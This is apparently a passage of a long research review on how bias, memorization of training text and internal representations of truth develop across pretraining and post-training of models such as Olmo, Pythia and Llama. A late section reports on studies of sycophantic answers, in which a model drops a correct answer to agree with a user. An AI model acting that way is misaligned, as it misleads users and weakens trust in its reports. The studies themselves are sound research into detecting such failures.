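Thaler and colleagues suggest that more balanced post-training data caused the shift. Men outnumbered women 61 to 39 percent in the SFT data, a smaller gap than in the pretraining data. The preferred answers in the preference pairs were also more balanced than the rejected ones. These comparisons don't prove the cause, and the prompts changed too. The base model completed unfinished statements, while the tuned models answered questions, so the new format could explain some of the apparent effect of SFT.

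### The same question in Olmo 3

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the newer Olmo 3 7B at four stages of training. They had the four versions write a total of 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender.

Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RL. If half of the base model's workers had been women, about 76 percent would be women after RL. Most of the increase came with SFT, and the later increases are less certain because the uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap heavily. Occupation affected the worker's gender far more than training stage did, with carpenters almost always men and secretaries usually women.

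The two OLMo generations differ even before post-training. Relative to the US workforce, the first generation's base model underrepresented women, while Olmo 3's base model overrepresented them in nearly all of the 84 occupations Gadhia and colleagues considered. Olmo 3's mid-training includes assistant-style text, which might explain part of the difference, but so might the different prompts.

Simple word counts don't explain the shift during SFT either. Female words were 7.7 percent more common than male ones in Olmo 3's SFT data, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

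In a second test, where the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The gain for stories about women was only 0.27 after SFT and was no longer statistically significant after DPO or RL. Although post-training made women more common in the stories, it mainly increased variety in stories about men.

Post-training also had mixed effects on bias in hiring decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested Olmo across its post-training stages and found that age bias worsened by 5 percent during SFT and hardly changed afterwards. SFT also increased the weight the model gave to applicants' qualifications more than any other stage did. Meanwhile, a small but statistically significant effect of being Black disappeared. These results come from one model, but they show that post-training does not always reduce bias.

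Evidence from inside the models, including fairness probes on the 360 Amber checkpoints, points more toward pretraining. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located individual neurons associated with social bias in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and found that their distribution changed very little across eight post-training checkpoints. The paper concludes by elimination that the model learned most of these patterns during pretraining, but it didn't test any pretraining checkpoints.

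Work on arbitrary preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, may help reconcile these findings. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) called such a preference "deep" if the model kept it when they put the question in different everyday scenarios, and "shallow" if it didn't. In Olmo 3, deep preferences affected 9.8 percent of questions in the base model and 12.6 percent after RL, while shallow ones rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. Social bias may behave the same way, with lasting associations forming in pretraining and prompt-specific habits forming later. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied the same division for cognitive biases.

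### Political stances and values

Political opinions also originate partly in pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) collected responses to 239 policy statements from four training stages of Olmo 3 7B, using 72 wordings per statement and 30 samples per wording. All four stages leaned the same way across eight policy issues, for example toward more social welfare and against looser migration rules. The base model's stances were weaker, and on two issues they were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

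The training data leaned the same way, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the pretraining data and 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data. The model's stances correlated with those in the data at 0.92 for pretraining and 0.96 for SFT. But the two datasets are so similar that either could correlate highly with any version of the model, so these correlations can't show which stage's data mattered most.

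Experiments on post-training can separate the stages more clearly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on different data and saved checkpoints during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its average probability of a neutral response on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came within the first 9 percent of SFT. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed neutrality and raised support by 0.15. Both models moved toward the majority stance in their training data, as 72 percent of the relevant WildChat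 examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed much less, and Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal. On climate change, however, two of the three methods they tested raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.20 and 0.27.

They suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets expressed values too similar to teach the model a new stance. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When DPO favored the supportive answers, support on immigration rose by 0.53, more than the shifts measured during SFT. A reinforcement learning method that penalizes departures from the SFT model left support almost unchanged. How far preference training moves a model's values thus depends on both the contrast within the pairs and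 the training method, and values that stay stable after SFT in one model may not in another.

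## When do models memorize their training text?

Models begin to memorize particular passages within the first 1 percent of pretraining, at about the time gender bias appears. They usually become able to reproduce whole passages word for word later, and the number of passages they can reproduce keeps growing until the end of pretraining. Models also forget passages that stop appearing in the training text. Training a base model to be an assistant makes it less likely to output memorized text, but later fine-tuning can cause it to output some of that text again.

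Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, because researchers need the exact training text as well as the checkpoints to know what a model could have memorized.

### What counts as memorized

The usual test, 32-extractability, requires a model to continue a passage exactly from a 32-token prompt. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a shorter prompt. Suppose the training text contains "Their email address is me@alice.com". If a model given "Their email address" continues with "is me@alice.com", the passage is 3-extractable (counting each word as one token). The model always picks its most probable next token, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

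They also use a less strict score, the share of the 32 tokens that the model gets right. In one of their invented examples, the true text after "The patient name is" begins with "Jane Doe", and the model writes "John Doe" followed by a mostly correct sentence. This output scores 0.7 even though it gets the patient's name wrong.

Running all the training text through a model would take about a third as much compute as training the model. Biderman and colleagues therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, could reproduce 1.62 percent of these passages, or more than 2 million.

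Some of the text that models memorize may be private. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found that models memorize verbs and adjectives later than nouns and numbers, which make up names, addresses and phone numbers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies of invented people to their models' training text. When a biography had appeared 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of it could almost always pick out a missing detail from a list of options, but an attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

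Copyright is the other main concern. US courts are deciding whether training on copyrighted books is "fair use", a legal exception that permits some unlicensed copying, and evidence that a model can reproduce a book weakens the developer's case. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes how researchers extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B.

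Exact reproduction is an imperfect measure of either risk. It misses some leaks. Wei and colleagues could also recover personal details from models trained only on paraphrases of the biographies. It also counts some passages that a model can work out without memorizing them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from the training data of a small OLMo 2 model and trained it again. The new model could still complete a substantial share of the passages.

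### Repeated passages and rare ones

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted Pythia's memorized passages into three kinds.

| Kind | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licenses, website boilerplate, Bible verses |
| Reconstruction | A repeating or counting pattern | "Go Go Go", numbered lists, chapter indexes |
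| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and religious text in unusual versions |

Recitation makes up most of what Pythia memorizes, but its share shrinks during training. Prashanth and colleagues tracked the 12B model across checkpoints and found that recollection grew fastest for most of the run. Seeing the same licenses repeatedly therefore can't explain all of the growth in memorization. Recollection also made up a larger share of memorized passages in larger models, from 4.5 percent in the smallest to 11.3 percent in the largest.

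A recollected passage may be less rare than its copy count suggests. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model learns small differences between versions of a common text, such as two translations of the same verse. A 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues cites work by Huang and others, which found that true verbatim memorization requires a fair amount of repetition. Many apparent cases of memorization after one exposure turned out to be templates or frequent patterns.

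### Predicting what the final model will memorize

A developer who could tell early on that a model was going to memorize some medical records could stop the run and remove them. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether partly trained Pythia models give that warning. To compare checkpoints, they looked at the first 23 million training sequences, which every checkpoint they tested had trained on. The results for the 12B model were:

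| Share of training completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Precision is the share of a checkpoint's memorized passages that the final model also memorized. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized passages that the checkpoint could already reproduce.

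If the medical records are extractable at the first checkpoint, they will very probably be extractable at the end. If they aren't, the developer has learned little, because half of what the finished model can reproduce isn't extractable yet. To catch nine in ten of those passages, the developer has to wait until 86 percent of the training is done and most of the money is spent. A false alarm wastes part of a training run, but a missed passage leaves the developer with an expensive model that leaks private text.

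Small models are also poor predictors of which passages a larger model will memorize. A fully trained 1.4B model, which takes about 12 percent of the 12B model's computation, could reproduce 55 percent of the passages that the 12B model memorized. That is slightly more than the 12B model's own checkpoint at 16 percent of training, but still far too low to rule out memorization of a passage by the 12B model because the smaller model can't reproduce it. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, so older accounts of this work may be too optimistic.

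### Earlier signs in the loss

Exact reproduction may be a poor early warning of memorization because it requires the model to get every token right. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for earlier signs in the loss, which also reflects partial learning. They compared 32 recited and 32 recollected passages that the final model could reproduce with 32 repeated and 32 rare passages that it could not. All passages were 64 tokens long, and they filtered out code and repetitive text. The figures below are for the 1B Pythia model unless stated otherwise.

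The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the comparison groups after about 256 steps, or half a billion tokens. The loss on recollected passages diverged after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Both happened within the first 1 percent of training.

By step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the rate for other passages. The test supplied the correct text before each token, so one mistake did not affect later predictions. Exact reproduction lagged well behind, as would be expected when every token must be correct. Almost half of the memorized passages were 32-extractable by about the midpoint of training.

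The model was still learning basic grammar during this early period. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, reached its first plateau around step 10,000. Memorization can therefore start before a model has finished learning general patterns.

Eichin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which passages the final model would memorize. It was right 84.4 percent of the time using only the loss at step 10,000, and 90.6 percent with added measurements of how training updates affected each passage. The added measurements helped more in the 6.9B model, raising accuracy from 77.3 to 88.3 percent.

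These numbers look much better than the recall figures from 2023, but the task was easier because half of the passages in the sample were memorized, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 in Pythia's training data. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on the full data, it would flag about six passages that weren't memorized for every memorized one it caught. A developer worried about a short list of sensitive documents might accept that many false alarms. Eichin and colleagues say that computing their measurements for the whole dataset is infeasible, so developers can't yet use this method to screen all of it.

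### Why repeated passages need repeating

The extra measurements come from a formula that splits the effect of a training update on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

*Sensitivity* is how strongly the loss on the passage changes when the weights move. *Update size* is how far the update moves them. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. At 1, the two directions match. At 0, the update doesn't change the loss, and below 0 it raises it. With the other two factors equal, an update with an alignment of 0.36 lowers the loss twice as much as one with 0.18.

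Eichin and colleagues computed alignment separately for updates from the passage itself and updates from other training text. Alignment with updates from a passage's own copies was highest for recited passages, at 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training. It was about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for both comparison groups. Sensitivity and update size changed in broadly similar ways in all four groups, so they explain less of the difference.

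Other training text had the opposite effect on recited passages. Its alignment with them was negative from step 256 onward and grew more negative until the end of training. So learning from other documents kept undoing part of what the model had learned about a software license, and the next copy of the license restored it. Weight decay, which routinely shrinks every weight slightly, also worked against recited passages. Most of this overwriting took place in the model's lowest layers.

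Alignment with other text stayed near zero for recollected passages, so a few exposures were enough for the model to memorize them. But alignment was also near zero for the rare passages that the model never memorized. The model gained more from the few copies of the recollected passages, and the study doesn't explain why.

An intervention provides evidence that the measurements identify weights involved in memorization. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights by their contribution to memorization up to step 2,000 and set about one in 5,000 of them to zero in the final model. Almost none of the 64 memorized passages remained extractable, while the loss on the comparison passages changed only modestly. In models of up to 1 billion weights, but not in larger ones, disabling a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) removed most of the memorization.

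The sample is small, with 32 passages per group, and all the models are Pythias of at most 6.9 billion weights. The alignment figures are also partly simulated. Pythia's checkpoints lack the optimizer's state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated it and inserted the passages into a batch from the end of the training data to see what an update would do. The loss curves don't depend on this simulation.

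The exact-match test may also be an unreliable way to date when a model memorizes a passage, because small differences in computation seem to change the result. Eichin and colleagues took their memorized passages from the list published with the 2023 study, but they could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of them with the same models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

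### Forgetting, and whether position matters

If training on other text overwrites a memorized passage, a model should forget the passage once it stops seeing it. Tirumala and colleagues tested this by interrupting training, training the model once on a set of new text, and then resuming with the usual data. They then tracked the share of tokens in the new text that the model predicted correctly. This "forgetting curve" dropped quickly, then flattened at a level they call the forgetting baseline. Showing the text several times before resuming raised the baseline slightly.

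The baseline was higher in larger models, which Tirumala and colleagues take to mean that larger models forget less. But any good model can predict many of the tokens in English text it has never trained on, and larger models do this better, so memory accounts for only part of the baseline.

One experiment introduced the new text at three different points in training, and the baseline barely changed. This suggests that timing doesn't matter, but the result may not hold for large models, which usually go through their data about once. The model in the experiment had only 125 million weights and went through the same 103 million tokens dozens of times.

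Hubble is a more realistic test. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random how often each item appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the data. Differences in memorization between items therefore come from the number of copies rather than, for example, from common phrases being easier to learn.

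Six of the 1B models received the insertions during only part of training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, intermediate checkpoints showed that the model had learned them, but the finished model no longer had them memorized. When they came in the last quarter, the model retained more of them than a model that received the same insertions throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. They also recommend training on more data, because the 8B model memorized text less well when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

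The original Pythia paper reached a different conclusion. Its researchers expected models to memorize later text more often, but they found memorized passages spread roughly at random through the training order. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues relied on this result when they suggested moving sensitive text to the start of training, where a developer could check early whether the model had memorized it. Wei and colleagues give similar advice for nearly the opposite reason.

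Later analyses of the same Pythia models contradict the original finding. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, defined memorization as the difference that training on a passage makes to how well the model predicts it. They estimated this by comparing passages from a given training step with held-out passages that the model never trained on:

memorization = (change in score on trained passages) − (change in score on held-out passages)

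The score is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the text, and each change is the difference from the score just before that training step. Subtracting the second change removes the model's general improvement, which Tirumala and colleagues' baseline does not remove. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization depended on a passage's position in the data and on the learning rate, which sets how large the updates are.

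Other work supports this conclusion. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) detected traces of the training order in Pythia's predictions, most clearly in the 6.9B model. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also reports that training order strongly affects loss. In the 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues, including two members of the original Pythia team, accept that the refined methods confirmed the team's first hypothesis.

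A likely reason for the original null result is that most 32-extractable passages in Pythia are recitations. When a license appears hundreds of times, its copies are spread throughout training, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. Position should matter most for text whose copies are confined to one part of training, as in Hubble's timing experiment.

Memorization also depends on more than how recently the model saw the text. The position paper cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way into training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Hubble's advice about early placement is also based on 1B models, and Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less. A much larger model may therefore still retain text from the first quarter of training when training ends.

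### What post-training hides

Assistants recite much less of their training text than base models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a good deal of text from copyrighted books, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced hardly any. After they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of the missing text.

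In similar experiments, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were each fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose. After training on Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, but training on machine-written stories had little. The Murakami and Woolf novels didn't contain the reproduced passages, which suggests that fine-tuning restored access to text from pretraining.

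The size of the effect is in dispute. Liu and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, counting any match of five or more words across 100 attempts per excerpt. Cooper argues that such short matches may be coincidences, and that the detailed summaries in the prompts may reveal some of the wording. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports the objection to short matches. In the tests on other authors, 77 percent of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words, and less than 6 percent came from runs of 50 or more.

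Cooper still accepts as genuine the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words. Cooper also considers it well established that fine-tuning can expose text memorized earlier, citing a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT. The headline percentages are unreliable, but there is good evidence that at least some memorized text survives post-training. If an assistant fails to recite a passage, that is therefore weak evidence that the passage is gone, especially if outsiders can fine-tune the model.

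Deliberately removing memorized text doesn't work well yet either. Wei and colleagues tested three "unlearning" methods, which train a model to stop reproducing specific text, on their largest Hubble model. All three weakened the model's memorization of the targeted passages, but also of similar passages it was supposed to keep.

Models can also memorize the post-training data itself. Because this data comes last in training, the findings on position suggest that models should retain it well. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) treats this as an open question and gives two reasons for doubt. First, post-training often excludes parts of the prompt from the loss, so the model gets no direct training on those tokens. Second, earlier work by Pappu and others found that models memorize less during reinforcement learning than during instruction tuning with the same amount of computation.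 None of these studies tracked memorized passages through SFT, DPO and RL in turn, so it remains unclear which stage suppresses them most.

### Gradual by token, sudden by passage

Memorization starts early and proceeds continuously when measured token by token. Eichin and colleagues' loss curves separate within the first 1 percent of training, and most of their measurements stabilize by about step 20,000, or 14 percent of the run. They conclude that later training mostly refines and maintains what the model has already memorized.

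When measured by strict extraction, each passage becomes memorized in a single jump. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues found a large spike in the number of passages with a perfect score, though they had expected the number to fall off smoothly as the share of correct tokens rose. So once a model gets most of a passage right, it often gets all of it right. But passages make this jump at different times, so the total number memorized rises gradually. In the 12B Pythia model, Prashanth and colleagues found that the total grew throughout training, though more slowly than the amount of text the model had seen.

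Hubble shows a similar lag when the number of copies varies instead of the amount of training. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization of Wikipedia passages showed up in the loss at four copies but didn't show up in exact reproduction until 16.

Part of the late rise in strict extraction may also come from how researchers choose passages. *Train Once, Answer All* selected passages that one OLMo 2 checkpoint could reproduce, and the share of extractable passages peaked at that checkpoint. Eichin and colleagues chose from passages that the final Pythia models could reproduce, which favors the end of the run because it excludes passages that a model could reproduce halfway through training but later forgot.

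## When do models come to represent truth, and do they then tell it?

Early in pretraining, as models learn facts, they begin to represent whether a statement is true. This representation strengthens gradually for most of pretraining, and for simple factual statements, post-training leaves it almost unchanged. Models' answers don't improve as steadily. Rates of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) fluctuate throughout pretraining, and preference training and RL often make models overconfident.

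### Knowing, representing and saying

A model *knows* the capital of France if it can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It *represents* the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" as false if its activations for that sentence differ consistently from those for true sentences. It *says* what is true if it answers "Paris" when a user asks, even if the user seems to expect "Rome". A base model can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, it may add another wrong answer to a quiz transcript full of wrong answers, because that is a likely continuation.

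In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. They tested each fact in wordings the models had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorized sentence wouldn't help. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as the most frequent birthplaces. Their scores then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the models gradually learned which facts belonged to whom.

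During the flat period, the models were forming the attention patterns that connect a name to its facts. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the flat period disappeared.

The models began to hallucinate at the same time as they learned facts about the people in their training data. They gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in the data, though they were less confident than about people who were. Before that, they had spread their predictions over the common answers, which is the best a model can do for a person it has no data on.

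### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the usual test of whether a model says what is true. Its 817 questions are based on common misconceptions. One question, in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The correct answer is Nauru. Vatican City is the tempting answer, but it is smaller than a square mile. The best model in the original study answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people.

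*TruthfulQA* reports that larger models repeated more misconceptions and gives two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at imitating their training text, errors included, or the questions may happen to exploit other weaknesses of large models. If imitation is the cause, longer pretraining could also lower the TruthfulQA score, which would fit the apparent decline that Liu and colleagues saw in Amber.

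*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, explains part of the problem. Many wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so a model that sees all the options can do well by choosing the odd one out. The creators' original method avoided this by comparing the probabilities a model gave to each answer, and they have since released a corrected multiple-choice version.

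### Early probes on Amber

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to look for truthfulness inside a model during pretraining. They trained probes for five properties on all 360 Amber checkpoints.

| Property | Dataset | What the probe had to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | True and false answers |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and non-toxic statements about minorities |
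| Privacy | ConfAIde | Examples that do and don't respect privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped and fair sentences |
| Robustness | SST-2 | Original sentences and copies with some letters changed between upper and lower case |

At every checkpoint, they trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's 32 layers on 80 percent of the examples and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated until the end. It was highest in the middle layers.

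The researchers also estimated mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one set of numbers from another. The mutual information between the activations and the labels kept rising throughout pretraining, while that between the activations and the original input rose and then fell. They interpret this rise and fall as a short phase of "fitting" followed by a long one of "compression". So the representations seem to level off early by one measure but keep improving by another.

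They then tested whether a truthfulness direction computed at the halfway checkpoint could steer the finished chat model, AmberChat. Its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.39 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 when they used AmberChat's own direction. The share of informative answers barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.93, so the gain did not come just from avoiding the questions. Fine-tuning all of AmberChat's weights on correct answers raised truthfulness only to 0.42.

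The experiment shows that AmberChat could give many more truthful answers than it did by default, and that steering it with a direction from halfway through pretraining was enough to produce them. The same direction also cut toxic output from 9.2 to 3.6 percent and improved the privacy score, but it lowered the fairness and robustness scores. Steering for fairness lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.29.

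The probe results are weaker evidence about truth. Qian and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the probes may detect differences in wording instead. According to the project page *judging by the cover*, 25 percent of TruthfulQA's true answers start with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. The early rise in probe accuracy therefore can't establish when Amber began to represent truth.

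The probes at least detect something that training creates. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. On the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, all four scored 1, which is perfect separation. On a version of the model with random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

### How a direction for truth could form

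Pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, so it is not obvious why a model would represent the difference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that models do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

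Their evidence for this in real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But those labels concern whether an event happened, and an article can correctly report that several things did not happen.

To study the idea in isolation, they built a toy dataset. Each example consists of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

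Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes. A model that has learned every fact but ignores the first pair will always give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100, or 0.802. A model that checks the first pair can do better. If the first attribute is correct, the second almost certainly is too. If the first is wrong, the second is random, and each attribute should get a probability of 0.01. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on the second one by approximately:

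saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 0.72 bits when 80 percent of the examples are true (ρ = 0.8). It peaks at 1 bit when half are true and falls to 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Ordinary next-token training therefore favors a model that tracks whether the first pair was true, even though no one labels the pairs as true or false.

In a model with a single layer, the mechanism works as follows:

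1. The model learns the facts. The subject "capital of France" adds a vector that predicts "Paris".
2. The model learns to subtract what it has already read. The attribute "Paris" adds a vector that counts against "Paris" as a prediction. Similar positive and negative terms develop for the subjects.
3. When the model reaches the second subject, it combines these vectors. If the first pair was true, the expected and observed attributes largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. If the pair was false, they don't cancel.
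4. Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales vectors to a common length, enlarges what remains of the shorter vector. After a true pair, this strengthens the prediction of the correct second attribute. After a false pair, the predictions stay more spread out.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, normalization also generally allows a linear probe to separate true from false pairs at the first attribute, which no linear probe can do without it.

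They also trained all the weights of a one-layer model on data with 512 subjects and 99 percent true examples. The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the model stopped assigning a high probability to the correct second attribute when the first pair was false. Raising the share of true examples made the direction appear later, and it never appeared when every example was true. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences also memorized the facts before developing a truth direction.

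In this setting, the truth direction lowers the loss partly by making the model less likely to write a correct statement after a false one, so representing truth can make a model's text less truthful.

### How far larger models show the same

Llama 3 8B is sensitive to false context, as the hypothesis predicts. In one comparison, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. Steering the model along the direction from "false" to "true" tended to raise the probability again, which suggests that this direction has some effect on its answers.

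To see how truth encoding develops during training, Ravfogel and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. They gave each checkpoint a series of statements, either all true or all false, followed by a fact to complete. They measured how often the model completed the fact correctly and how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones.

| Training step | Tokens (billions) | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
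|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 126 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 83.5% | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The untrained model's probe score is 0.12 away from 0.5, the score for guessing, so differences of that size may be noise. The score is first clearly above chance at step 5,000, about 3.5 percent of the way through training. It then rises gradually along with the number of facts the model knows.

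Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the toy model's two phases, because memorization rises quickly at first and the effect of false context on the model's uncertainty keeps growing after memorization has slowed. But they acknowledge that the second phase is more gradual than in the toy model and starts before memorization levels off. They suspect this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. The table shows little sign of the toy model's abrupt change.

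The mechanism in Pythia may also differ from the toy model's. They found no evidence that layer normalization creates Pythia's truth signal, and the signal builds up across many layers. The toy model shows one way a truth direction can form, but not necessarily how it formed in Pythia.

### What carries over to the assistant

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They computed directions for truth and refusal in each model, then tested whether the base model's directions also worked in the post-trained versions. They trained their truth probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, which is a harder test than training and testing on the same dataset.

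The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A steering effect of 1 would mean steering completely reversed the model's true-or-false judgments.

| Test on the Instruct model | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: probe accuracy on statements about cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Truth: steering effect on the same statements | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refusal: harmful requests refused after removing the direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
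| Refusal: harmless requests refused after adding the direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The truth direction carried over almost completely from the base model to the Instruct model. On all six datasets, the base model's probe came within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the Instruct model.

The base model's refusal direction carried over only partially to a model that had been through SFT alone. Adding the direction made that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but with the direction removed, the model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests. This SFT model comes from Ai2's Tülu 3 project, and Meta's Instruct model wasn't trained from it, so comparing the two can't show how refusal changes after SFT.

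Factual knowledge stayed in the same places after post-training. Du, Li and colleagues located it by copying activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one and checking where this changed its judgment to "true". The resulting maps for Llama's base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more. Copying activations from a base model into its post-trained version almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones.

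To study confidence, they examined "entropy neurons" instead of a direction. These neurons make a model's predictions more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain why post-training changes confidence.

The finding about truth may not extend beyond simple statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic answers, in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all the types of falsehood together did well on a chat model, so that model still contained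 the information. But a lie detector trained only on simple facts would miss many of the false answers an assistant gives to agree with its user.

### Whether answers improve as well

In Pythia 6.9B, the representation of truth and the ability to complete simple facts improved together. *Hallucination Detox* (2024) tested what models say more broadly, measuring hallucination at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints in models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The scores kept rising and falling until the end of training, even as the loss converged. In question answering, earlier checkpoints matched the correct answers best. Some of this variation may be noise in the tests, as with the bias benchmarks, but the scores don't show a steady decline in hallucination as models learn more facts.

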